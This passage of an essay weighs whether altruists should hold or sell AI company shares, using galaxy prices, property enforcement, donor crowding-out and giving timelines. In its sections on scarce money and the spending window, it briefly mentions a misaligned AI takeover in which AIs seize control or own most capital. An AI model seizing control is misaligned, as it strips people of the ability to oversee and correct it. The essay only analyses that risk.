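One reader doubted that enough people would sell, because giving everyone a claim on whole galaxies would create so much capital that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The scenario's figures support this doubt, since its citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and people with that income rarely need to sell anything. Some might also refuse on principle. Another reader expected religious believers to tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and others to copy them to prove their own loyalty. A believer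 who wanted a galaxy for the faith, and whose AI prevented any change of mind, would never sell it.

The plan would also make AI shares less valuable. With all research public and dozens of companies at the frontier, no company could charge much more than its rivals. The guess that Anthropic holdings will grow 22-fold as a share of world wealth depends on Anthropic owning 13% of everything. If 30 equal companies divided the industry's 60% instead, each would own 2%, and the same holdings would grow only about threefold.

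### The case against letting people sell

A critic of the epilogue would be grateful for a future as good as the one in *AI 2040*, but objects to its permanent underclass. The epilogue treats this underclass as tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards. The critic argues that this underestimates how much the inequality would matter. A person can use only so many mansions, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. The poor would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than the rich because of who happened to own what when advanced AI arrived.

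The critic also thinks that the prospect of a permanent division would do harm now. People who expect to keep forever whatever they hold on a certain date will take reckless risks to get more before then, and will fight safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement similarly warns that if people expect to divide the future according to bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion trying to strengthen their positions.

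The critic suggests two remedies that take nothing from the rich. The first is to ban people from selling their tickets or borrowing against them, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Allowing sales could concentrate ownership, as happened in Russia. In the 1990s ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. The second remedy is to allocate only the nearest thousand light-years at first, a small part of the Milky Way, and let later generations decide on each further shell of space. Readers pointed out that people might copy themselves to collect more portions, so the rules would have to count a person and all their copies as one claimant.

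Either remedy would largely defeat the purpose of holding AI shares to buy galaxies. A ban on sales would rule out buying any, and leaving most of space for later generations to allocate would keep nearly all of it off the market for a very long time.

### The price of a galaxy

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, estimates that if distant galaxies were ever auctioned, one would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. He isn't very confident in this estimate.

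He starts with about $500 trillion of assets in the world and about 20 billion galaxies within reach, counting each Milky Way's worth of ordinary matter as one galaxy. If the galaxies are together worth as much as those assets, each is worth $25,000. The auction price could be far higher because the economy will have grown, but $25,000 is a 20-billionth of world wealth today, and an investment that grows exactly as fast as world wealth will still be a 20-billionth of it at the auction.

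For the lower figure, Kwa supposes that the galaxies sell for only 1% of the value of world assets. He thinks that if they sold for less, whoever was in power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and either reverse the sales or shoot down the buyers' probes.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies that anyone could colonise at about 4 billion, which would make each one five times as expensive:

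| What buyers pay for all the galaxies together | Price of one, if there are 20 billion | Price of one, if there are 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As much as all assets ($500 trillion) | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| As much as all investable assets ($260 trillion) | $13,000 | $65,000 |
| 1% of all assets ($5 trillion) | $250 | $1,250 |

The number of galaxies matters less than three other assumptions. One is that the galaxies are worth no more than everything else put together. That is reasonable if bidders at an auction pay with what they already own, but much less so if everyone starts with a ticket, because the owners can refuse to sell. If the owners valued the galaxies at ten times everything else, the top price would be $250,000.

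The estimate also assumes that the buyer's investment keeps pace with world wealth. Kwa says this is the main way he could be wrong, because the very rich or AIs might have access to much better investments than everyone else. A holding that shrank to a tenth of its share of world wealth would buy a tenth as many galaxies. AI shares could do much better than average. If Anthropic shares grew 22-fold relative to world wealth, 14 of them, bought at the flotation price of $83, would be enough to buy a galaxy even if one cost $25,000. One commenter doubted that anybody could keep a constant fraction of world wealth for long without effort, because managers, revolutionaries or suppliers usually end up with the wealth. Another thought that today's capital earns returns because production requires it, and that it would lose this bargaining power once a sufficiently advanced factory could build almost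 anything.

The third assumption, which sets the lower figure, is that later rulers could still reverse the sale. If the settlement were permanent, they couldn't, and a galaxy might sell for much less than $250. Kwa's range therefore assumes a world where property rights last at least a thousand years but aren't guaranteed forever.

A millionth of the reachable universe would cost between $5 million and $500 million at his prices. Another forecaster estimated about $20 million. Whether buying it would be a good use of money depends on what else an altruist could do with $20 million.

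### Who would enforce the title?

The owner of a distant galaxy might not learn of an invasion for millions of years, and the neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than help. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that no government could protect property on this scale by punishing offenders afterwards. Enforcement would have to be local and prevent violations before they happened.

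The essay develops an idea that the space supplement to *AI 2040* mentions in passing. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short universal code. The code would forbid seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. To enforce it, the nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than everyone else in the colony, watch large factories and computers, and stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of itself. It could also guarantee contracts. Without it, a person on Earth who traded favours with someone in the Andromeda galaxy might keep their side of the bargain for two million years before learning that the other person had cheated.

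A shareholder who had exchanged AI stock for a galaxy would then depend on a machine designed before the first probe left. Forethought acknowledges that the scheme is itself a form of lock-in and that a mistake in the code could be disastrous. One bug could affect every colony if all the nightwatchmen were identical, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one failed. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless nightwatchmen could be guaranteed to enforce only the narrow code.

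The code could change after the sale, because Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote, and perhaps to collect taxes for public goods. A later majority might use such an update to redistribute galaxies. News of the vote would take about two and a half million years to reach Andromeda and might never reach the farthest galaxies, because the universe's expansion would already have carried them out of range. Later voters could not redistribute those galaxies, but the owners would be permanently bound by the terms their probe carried at launch.

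Even a perfectly enforced title to a galaxy might not bring the owner anything they could use on Earth. The nearest large galaxy is too far away for anything to come back from it on a human timescale, and by the time a probe reached the most distant ones, nothing could ever travel back. Someone who buys such a galaxy is buying the right to decide, once, what will happen there. That might suit an altruist who wants to fill it with happy beings, but not one who wants income to spend elsewhere. The owner's instructions might not last either. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. After that, nobody could stop the inhabitants from ignoring the instructions.

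### Owners whom others think undeserving

Until a settlement becomes permanent, people who consider it unfair can still try to overturn it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a way to give more people a stake in the settlement's success. In his Open Global Investment model, government-regulated private companies would develop advanced AI and sell shares to investors anywhere in the world. Foreigners who owned part of a company would have less reason to fear or sabotage it, and shareholders would hold their claims under corporate law that most countries already recognise.

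Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, objected that this would also legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, who he thought had made the world less safe. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion because he didn't want to endorse another AI company. When the company went public, it was worth 1,500 times as much, though dilution would have reduced an early investor's gain. If a settlement protected existing property, people who accepted such invitations would be permanently richer than those who refused out of caution.

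A defender of the proposal replied that these investors had followed the rules of the time, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax very large fortunes more, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and defeat the purpose of the model. Other readers suggested that early owners could give up part of their stakes, perhaps through a contract that took effect only if all the largest owners signed it.

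Bostrom's model would probably make AI shares safer, since a government that cancelled them would anger investors in many countries. But most of the world's people have little or nothing to invest, and could gain from an equal division of the windfall even if the investors came from many countries. Dai's objection also gives them a moral argument. A buyer of AI shares should therefore expect a settlement to take at least part of the windfall, even if it generally respects property.

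### The date on which the terms are fixed

How long a shareholder can wait to use their shares depends on the settlement. If it protects property and lets people trade claims to space, shares can still be exchanged afterwards. If it divides everything equally, a donor has to sell the shares beforehand and spend the money on something the division won't undo. If it fixes a ruling group's values, the money can affect the result only while the group is still deciding on those values or while someone can still prevent it from taking power.

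Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. Both measures would give donors more time to use their shares, but also governments and voters more time to take them away.

The scenario in *AI 2040* gives shareholders more than a decade after the 2029 agreement. *AI 2040* estimates that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Someone who waited until the transition had clearly gone well to sell their shares and decide what to fund might find that the terms of the long-run future were already final.

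## Do shares pay off only where altruistic money is least needed?

AI shares mostly pay off only where altruistic money is least needed, if "needed" refers to the good that money could have done before anyone knew how the transition would turn out. This is mostly untrue if "needed" refers to the good that money can do afterwards, because money can do nothing after the worst outcomes.

The worry has this form:

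1. AI shares pay only if the transition goes well enough for shareholders' title to survive.
2. Where it goes that well, the greatest dangers have passed, most people are rich, and many other donors have made money from the same shares.
3. An extra dollar does less good when there is less danger to avert, when fewer people are poor, and when other donors have plenty.
4. So AI shares deliver their money where it does the least good.

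Even if investors still own their AI shares, the danger may not have passed. A government could seize control of AI and let shareholders keep all their shares. Altruists would then have plenty to do and perhaps plenty of money, but the government might not let them spend it.

### Everyone else has saved too

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued against saving for life after AGI in the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He warned that a command economy might replace markets, a war might kill the saver, or new rulers might reward whoever their AI servants judged to be loyal. But he also thinks saving is a poor plan even if the savings survive intact.

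Kokotajlo argues that savers would soon run out of personal wants, because a planet might cost what a house costs now. Their altruistic and political aims would not run out, but in pursuing them they would compete with everyone else who had saved, which is most of the world. He put the money now being used to try to influence advanced AI in the billions of dollars, and the money that people are saving anyway at perhaps $100 trillion. On those figures, $1 million is a thousandth of a $1 billion total today and would be a hundred-millionth of the $100 trillion later.

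That comparison is too harsh, since most of the hundred trillion belongs to people who want to spend it on pensions and houses, not on other galaxies. Fewer savers have plans for other galaxies, but those who do are unusually likely to own AI shares. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. The donor waits, and the billion grows tenfold. But other donors hold AI shares too, and the $100 billion a year they are waiting to give also grows tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion is now 1% of $1 trillion a year.

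In this example, the donor's part falls from half to 1% because other people become able to sell their shares and give. It would fall just as far if the shares never rose.

The forecaster who expects Anthropic holdings to grow 22-fold relative to world wealth adds that money is worth less in worlds where Anthropic succeeds, because other donors will be richer and fewer easy opportunities to improve the long-run future will remain. The summary of Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* lists much the same two concerns. This makes Anthropic shares the opposite of a mission hedge. A donor would do better with an investment that paid when Anthropic failed, because like-minded donors would then be short of money.

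But rich donors crowd one another out only if they fund the same things. The same forecaster guesses that Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company and its staff 24%. The founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, and the forecaster guesses that the staff have pledged 65% of theirs. Together, these pledges would come to nearly a quarter of Anthropic, yet the forecaster expects the donors to spend only about 5% of the company's value well. A critic of Anthropic expects most of the donations to fund the kind of inoffensive research that AI companies already do, and doubts that the biggest donors will fund efforts to pause AI. Someone campaigning for a pause could therefore be short of funds even if donors in general had more than they could use.

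A reader of Carol N quotes Mowshowitz, who calls the case for waiting "bonkers". He thinks that by the time the saver wants to give, either AI will have killed or defeated us, or we will be winning, with plenty of money available and the best chances to change the outcome already past.

### Before the outcome and after it

Money can still help in only one of Mowshowitz's two cases, the one where we are winning, and even there perhaps not much. If AI has killed or defeated us, money could have helped earlier but no longer can.

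Suppose a river might flood a town, and one resident saves her money instead of paying for a wall that would keep the water out. If the river floods, it washes away the town and her savings. If it doesn't, she can use the money to build a school. Her savings survive only if the wall wasn't needed. That is a good reason to have paid for the wall, but it doesn't make the school worthless.

AI shares are in a similar position. In a world heading for a takeover, money could pay for research, outside audits or political campaigns that might prevent it. A shareholder who keeps the shares instead loses both the money and the chance to use it. In a world that would have gone well anyway, the shares survive, but the same spending would have changed little. So the worry is strong in this sense of need, though how strong depends on how much difference early spending could have made, which nobody knows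 well.

One commenter replied to Kokotajlo that people planning their own finances should prepare for long futures that they can affect, and can mostly ignore those in which everyone soon dies. Another answered that the deadly futures still matter to anyone who can make them less likely. The first reply suits someone saving for retirement, but altruists have to take the second seriously because they could give the money away while the outcome is still open.

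Once the outcome is settled, it is wrong to conclude that shares pay off only where altruistic money is least needed. A dollar may do less good in a rich, safe world than it would have done in the dangerous world before it, but it does more good than in a world where nobody can spend it. The remaining question is how much good it does.

### Wants that run out and wants that don't

Kokotajlo asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. A reader suggested living twice as long, if the extra half supplied the energy to keep a person going. Kokotajlo accepted this for people who value extra years almost in proportion to their number, so long as lifespan depends on wealth and the government doesn't guarantee it. Another reader thought people would pay heavily to make themselves cleverer, healthier and happier. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of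 The World*, Scott Alexander suspects there may be little to buy, because a basic income might cover enough computing for everyone to live in a virtual world of their own design. The rich could then outbid the poor only for prestige goods, such as land on Earth or objects made before the transition.

Altruistic wants differ in the same way. Someone who wants to end malaria has nothing left to fund once it is gone, and a vastly richer world could end it at little expense. But if they want as many flourishing lives as possible, their preferences are scope-sensitive: twice the resources are worth about twice as much to them. They have nearly as much use for the millionth galaxy as for the first. One forecaster thinks galaxies may be all that altruists have left to buy after an intelligence explosion.

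Wealth could also make other owners more altruistic. Once someone's personal wants are satisfied, if their concern for others isn't, they will spend most of a large enough fortune on others, even if that concern is weak. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts this reasoning but points out that it applies to any want that is slow to satisfy, selfish or not. A very rich person might want thousands of blissful copies of himself, shrines to his image, or more galactic art than a rival has. So far, the rich have not become much more generous as their personal wants were satisfied. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which earns $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion of that, or 6%.

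### How much surviving futures could differ

William MacAskill, the Forethought philosopher whom Carol N is answering, argues that the greatest stakes would remain even after humanity had survived. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is on average 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which would add 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

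These numbers are close to his own views. He used to think that a future in which humanity survives would, on average, achieve less than 1% of its possible value. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

A world of rich, safe people could still waste nine-tenths of its potential, partly because many moral mistakes harm those who can't complain. People have won rights by striking, marching and arguing for them, but the some 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do the same. In future, companies might design digital minds that work willingly and never object, even if their servitude is bad in some way. People might also fill distant galaxies with something harmless but nearly worthless instead of good lives. Each of these mistakes could persist however rich people became.

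MacAskill adds that rescuing a world from catastrophe may do less good than it seems to. A world that needed rescuing was probably badly coordinated, and so has worse prospects than average even after the rescue.

If he is even roughly right, a donor who arrives after the danger of extinction has passed may find most of the work still undone. But his calculations compare the value of solving each problem completely, and no donor can fund a complete solution. He thinks the strongest objection to his view is that surviving futures are hard to improve, so he claims only that work on improving them is in the same range of importance as preventing catastrophe. His view is also a weaker argument for saving than it first appears, because futures may differ enormously in value depending on choices people make during the transition. If so, the money has to arrive while those choices are still open.

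### What two billionths of the world could do

The commenter who advised planning for long-lasting futures also answered Kokotajlo's point about everyone else's savings. A saver with $1 million owns two billionths of the world's $500 trillion in wealth. Good investments might increase that fraction and confiscation might reduce it, and the commenter guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. But the saver would be competing only with money spent on the same questions, and people devote less than 3% of income to broadly altruistic ends, with hardly any of that going to the long-run future. On questions that most owners ignore, the saver might therefore have more than ten times the influence that two billionths would suggest.

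Trade could produce such a multiplier. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could end up with most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because few other people care as much about those coins. Similarly, if most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way, a minority who cared about the total amount of happiness might get nearly all the other galaxies in return for leaving the majority in peace. The bargain becomes harder as more people acquire scope-sensitive wants and bid for galaxies too. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would be about 1 in 100 of the people who still wanted more resources, which is also a tenfold advantage.

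Bargaining can expose altruists to extortion. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat great numbers of them unless an altruist paid. Altruists might lose much of their money to such threats, and if suffering counts for more than happiness, the harm from even a few threats being carried out could outweigh a lot of good.

Despite the tenfold multiplier, the commenter concluded that giving before the transition was probably better. Suppose another $10 billion for AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each million dollars would reduce it by one in a million. Ten times two billionths is two in a hundred million, so the early gift does about 50 times as much. The commenter, using rounder numbers, said 100.

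That calculation treats every surviving future as fully good. If an average one is worth only a tenth of the best, as MacAskill thinks, preventing a catastrophe is worth a tenth as much, while the saver's small slice could go from a tenth of its potential value to all of it. The early gift's advantage then falls from 50 times to between 5 and 6 times. Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds on these guesses, but a different guess about how much safety $10 billion buys could easily erase the remaining advantage.

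### Why rich owners might not fund what they all want

An altruist's own money would add little if other owners funded the same aims. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why they might not, even when those aims are widely popular. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of happy civilisations, so acting alone, each builds simulations. If they all built happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to them, making them a thousand times better off by their own standards. But each does better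 still if everyone else switches and they don't, so nobody switches unless they can bind one another to do so.

In a second example, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each person gets √*x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on ordinary comforts, 0.025 units from each dollar they spend on private projects such as simulations, and five trillionths of a unit from each dollar anyone spends on the shared good. A person acting alone spends $400 on comforts, the point beyond which another dollar of them would add less than 0.025 units, and puts the rest into private projects. Under an agreement that binds everyone to give equally, each dollar a person gives up sends ten billion dollars to the shared good. That gives the person 0.05 units, so they spend only $100 on comforts and nothing on private projects.

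| Who controls the $100 trillion | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Ten billion equal owners, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| The same owners under a binding agreement | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

In the middle row, everybody cares about the shared good but nobody pays for it, so an altruist with $1 million would be its only funder in a world worth $100 trillion.

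Governments usually get people to contribute to shared goods by taxing them. Forethought hoped that superintelligent advisers could arrange voluntary contracts instead, but came to doubt that this would work. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, each person has a reason to hope that enough others will sign without them. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

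An altruistic shareholder also couldn't cheaply persuade the others to give by matching their gifts. An owner who values a dollar spent on private projects a thousand times as much as a dollar given to charity would need $999 of matching money for every dollar given. The altruist would do almost exactly as well by spending the $999 directly.

If outcomes differ mainly in how far governments protect and tax private property, shares pay off more where altruistic money is more needed. Shares would be safest in a world that protected private property and taxed it lightly, and rich owners in that world would also be most likely to leave shared aims unfunded. A government strong enough to tax owners for the common good could fund those aims itself, and would probably take part of the shareholder's fortune to do so.

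The result depends on what people turn out to want, and Forethought is very unsure of this. People today seem to spend a fairly fixed part of their income on good causes, however much good a dollar can do. If that continued, shared aims would receive the same fraction of wealth with or without an agreement. A single ruler might also be a better funder than the table suggests. If his personal wants were fully satisfied, he would have nearly everything left for whatever else he cared about.

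### Would the very rich give it away?

In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander argues that people worry far too much about ending up with little in an unequal future. He thinks a few owners are unlikely to end up with everything, and that most people would be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei has promised to give at least 10% of his wealth to people who have less, so Alexander's worst case is that a person would still own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

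This is more serious than it sounds because the sums are so large. In the forecast where Anthropic owns 13% of the world after existing stakes in the company have halved, a founder who has 1.3% of the company today would own nearly a thousandth of the world. If wealth bought galaxies in proportion, and only 4 billion were within reach, a tenth of that fortune would buy about four million stars for every person now alive.

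But this depends on the founders actually giving. Their pledges are not legally binding, and billionaires as a group give away far less than the founders have promised. One reader who disagreed with Alexander thought that generosity towards distant strangers depends on cultural forces that nobody can predict well, and that superintelligence would probably transform the culture. Alexander has also imagined rich founders of space colonies competing for settlers by offering better conditions, in which case people might not have to rely on generosity. However, this competition would protect only the people whom the colony founders wanted to attract.

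Giving everyone a moon would also leave most of an altruist's scope-sensitive aims unmet. A donor who worries about digital minds, or about what happens in the other few billion galaxies, gains little from an oligarch's kindness to his fellow humans unless the oligarch shares those concerns.

Alexander's main advice supports the case against holding on to shares. He argues that if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to change the world, because anyone able to change it could find someone to pay them to do so, or not to. He would rather his readers use that chance to change the world than to get a slightly bigger moon than their neighbours.

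### Where money would be scarce, useless or abundant

After a misaligned takeover, money would be useless or nearly useless unless the AIs kept earning and investing under existing law. In that case, AIs would own most of the capital, so money from human donors would be scarce and could matter a great deal to people whom neither AIs nor governments had reason to support.

Under state capture, the answer depends on what the money is for. Rulers who wanted healthy subjects could pay for every vaccine with a tiny fraction of their budget, so an altruist's contribution would add nothing. Money for opposing the rulers would be useless at home but very scarce abroad, where a donor might be one of the few people rich and safe enough to provide it. The rulers may also neither support nor forbid some causes, such as the treatment of digital minds, and a donor could be the only funder of these while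 the rulers remained indifferent.

A surviving shareholder would have the most to do in the multipolar outcome. Money for ending poverty and disease would be abundant if even a little of the new wealth reached poorer people through taxes or gifts. But money for the long-run future could still be scarce if each owner left the funding to the others. How scarce would depend partly on whether Anthropic's founders and staff, who might by then be among the world's largest donors, wanted the same things as the shareholder.

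After value lock-in, how useful money is to an altruist depends on the terms of the lock-in. If they protect property and let people buy claims to space, money stays scarce for any scope-sensitive aim that few other bidders share. If they divide space equally, an altruist would rely more on persuasion than on money, since few people would need to sell their portions. If a ruling group had committed everything within reach to its own values, money would be useless for anything beyond Earth.

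## Could the shares be spent before the outcome is settled?

The shares could be spent before the outcome is settled, and holders who are free to sell can do so now. Anthropic's shares have multiplied in value and trade on a public exchange, courts enforce contracts, and nobody yet controls the transition. Altruists disagree about whether to spend now or wait for a later time, when their shares may be worth ten times as much and the outcome may be only months away.

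Selling before the outcome avoids the conflict between payoff and need, because the seller doesn't have to own anything afterwards. Share prices depend on expected profits, so if AI advances quickly, investors may pay for decades of profits long before the company earns them. The buyer also takes on the risk that a government or an AI will cancel the shares. A founder who sells $1 billion of stock in a dangerous year has $1 billion to spend that year, even if the stock is worthless the next. Investors mostly ignore the risk of a takeover when they price shares, so the seller doesn't have to offer a discount for it.

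### What could close the window

An intelligence explosion might leave too little time to spend the money well. A donor with $10 billion would have to give away about $27 million a day to spend it all in a year. Nobody would tell donors when their time was about to run out, either. Someone who plans to sell at ten times today's price will miss the chance if an AI or a government takes control when the shares have only quadrupled.

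Selling in steps reduces this danger. Suppose a donor with $100 million in shares sells a fifth of the remaining shares each time the price doubles. After three doublings, the donor has raised about $206 million and still owns shares worth about $410 million. A donor who sold nothing would have $800 million in shares, but would have funded nothing if they then became worthless.

Donors could also lose the money in a crash while the danger remained. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Pau points out in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its flotation, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. If prices fell because AI progress had stalled, donors would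 at least have more time, but if the cause was a panic among lenders or a war, they would be poorer and AI might be just as close.

Governments can stop sales altogether. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months when the First World War began, and the Moscow Exchange stopped trading shares for nearly a month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Foreign holders there were unable to sell for much longer. In both cases people still owned their shares. A government that feared an attack on its data centres might halt trading in AI companies' shares, and a donor who had planned to sell that month would be unable to raise the cash.

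### The case for waiting

In a July 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, not before it. They think a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, because markets have not priced it in.

Their other main reason is that AI would make organisations much easier to expand. A research group that wants to grow from 20 people to 2,000 has to find, train and learn to manage the new staff, which takes years however much money it has. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, the group could grow as fast as it could pay for more copies of them. MacAskill and Davidson would have these AI researchers work on making the rest of the transition safer, through areas such as defences against biological attack, information security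 and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). They would also fund neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. Prices would shift as thinking became cheap, and they expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

A hundredfold gain is a lot to expect from a company already worth $1.5 trillion. It would make Anthropic worth $150 trillion, or 30% of all the wealth in the world today. A tenfold gain would take it to 3%. Anthropic's earliest shareholders have already had gains like those the podcast predicts, so their case for waiting depends on making such gains a second time. One reader of the Carol N reply to MacAskill scoffed that if outsize returns were so easy, anyone able to earn them should start a rival to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. That isn't quite fair, because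 MacAskill recommends betting on a forecast about AI, which takes no trading skill. But investors can lose money even if the forecast is right, as clients of Situational Awareness found in July.

Besides crowding out by other donors, MacAskill and Davidson raise several objections to their own argument. Too much spending might attract grifters or distort a field. Donors might also stop caring about their original aims while they wait, though they could guard against this by irrevocably giving control to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, because someone with $10,000 can add it to an existing group's budget and doesn't need AI to create new ways to spend it.

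Forethought's list of topics for the discussion includes neither expropriation nor an AI takeover, and one listener remarked that MacAskill hardly talks about risk. The omission is strange because Davidson's own work on coups describes the intelligence explosion as a time when a few people could seize power. They could freeze a donor's account during the same months when Davidson wants the donor to spend.

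### How much to spend by 2029

Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, saw a draft of MacAskill's argument, and Carol N replied on its behalf in August 2026. According to the reply, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own estimate was 30% to 50%.

A donor with $1 billion would spend $50 million early under MacAskill's plan and $300 million to $500 million under Manifund's. Both plans leave at least half the money invested. If the donor spent the early money at once and the rest grew tenfold, MacAskill's plan would leave $9.5 billion for later and Manifund's would leave $5 billion to $7 billion. So Manifund's plan is better only if the extra $250 million to $450 million it spends early does more good than $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion would do later.

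Carol N gives two reasons why it might. One is the growth of other donors' AI shares. The other is that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn a reputation with outsiders, while their funders learn from the results which grants were worth making.

Suppose an organisation can double the amount it spends well each year. If it starts with $5 million in 2027, it can use $40 million in 2030. A donor with $1 billion to give in 2030 would need 25 such organisations. Unless AI removes the limits on growth, somebody would have to have started them in 2027, at a total cost of $125 million that year.

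MacAskill accepts much of this. He distinguishes ordinary donations from spending that prepares a donor to give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time, and says the preparatory spending will often look best. Carol N replies that the two are much the same, since an ordinary grant to a good young organisation also prepares it to use more money later. If so, MacAskill's reasoning supports giving much more than 5%.

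He also worries that his whole argument might fail because learning to give well at scale can't be hurried. A donor makes a grant, waits to see what happens, and adjusts the next grant in response. If each round takes a year, a donor who starts in 2027 will have completed three rounds by 2030, when a donor who waited until then is just starting. AI advisers could analyse the results within minutes, but donors would still have to wait for the grants to produce them.

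Some useful projects are slow for physical reasons. Denkenberger, a commenter on Carol N's reply, gives the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger also expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise a lot as AGI approaches, so this work would have to be finished well before the explosion in which MacAskill wants to spend.

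It is harder to say whether donors could spend so much well today. MacAskill thinks the opportunities worth taking now amount to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N points to politics, where candidates and their backers were on course to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections, and argues that having wise leaders during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Spending on that scale is evidence that politics can absorb money, but not that another dollar changes much. Carol N also proposes giving $100 million to Manifund's own grantmakers and buying Hampshire College, a small college in Massachusetts, then boasts of having spent a few hundred million dollars in five seconds. Carol N is joking, but the joke rather supports MacAskill, who doubts that there are many good opportunities, not that donors could find something to buy.

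Zvi Mowshowitz goes much further than Manifund. In a passage that Denkenberger quotes, he writes that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money "as quickly as possible" to make it go well. He doesn't object to hedging across different futures or to people saving for themselves, but he opposes buying AI shares to give more later, partly because he thinks it speeds up AI if it has any effect at all. Buying shares probably does speed up AI when the company itself sells them, as Anthropic did in November. Buying them from another investor on Nasdaq gives the company nothing directly, and an employee who already owns shares speeds up AI very little by keeping them.

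His main objection is that the money would arrive too late to matter. MacAskill's plan works only if there is a period when AI can do most research but nobody has won yet, and outsiders' money can make a difference during that period. Carol N suggests that MacAskill is more willing to wait because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value, and it might be clearer during the intelligence explosion how to steer towards a good one.

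Manifund's position seems the most sensible of the three for a donor with billions. The donor would keep a large stake in case MacAskill is right about the returns, and would pay now for the organisations and experience that his plan would also need. MacAskill and Mowshowitz mostly agree about donors with thousands, since MacAskill sees much less reason for them to wait.

### Buying researchers by the hour

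During the explosion, a donor would mainly buy computing power. Once AI systems can do research, the amount of research depends largely on how many copies are running, and each copy needs chips. A donor could rent the chips, pay for access to a capable model, and set thousands of copies to work on a safety problem the same afternoon. If one AI researcher cost $10 an hour to run, $1 billion would buy 100 million hours, or 50,000 working years.

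But the donor would be bidding against AI companies such as Anthropic, whose roughly $900 billion of commitments have already reserved much capacity years ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also spent $5 billion on computing at shorter notice, which turned a $974 million profit in the second quarter into an operating loss in the third. So computing can be bought at short notice, but a donor with $1 billion could have bought only a fifth of what Anthropic did.

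The price of computing would probably rise for the same reason as the shares. If AI labour became so valuable that a donor's shares rose tenfold and the price of computing rose fivefold, the donor could rent only twice as many chips as before. The best reply to this objection is that each chip might do far more research by then, but that doesn't help if the owners won't rent them out. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might earn more by using all its chips to improve its own models, and it might keep its best models to itself for fear of theft. A government might requisition the chips or forbid outsiders to run powerful systems.

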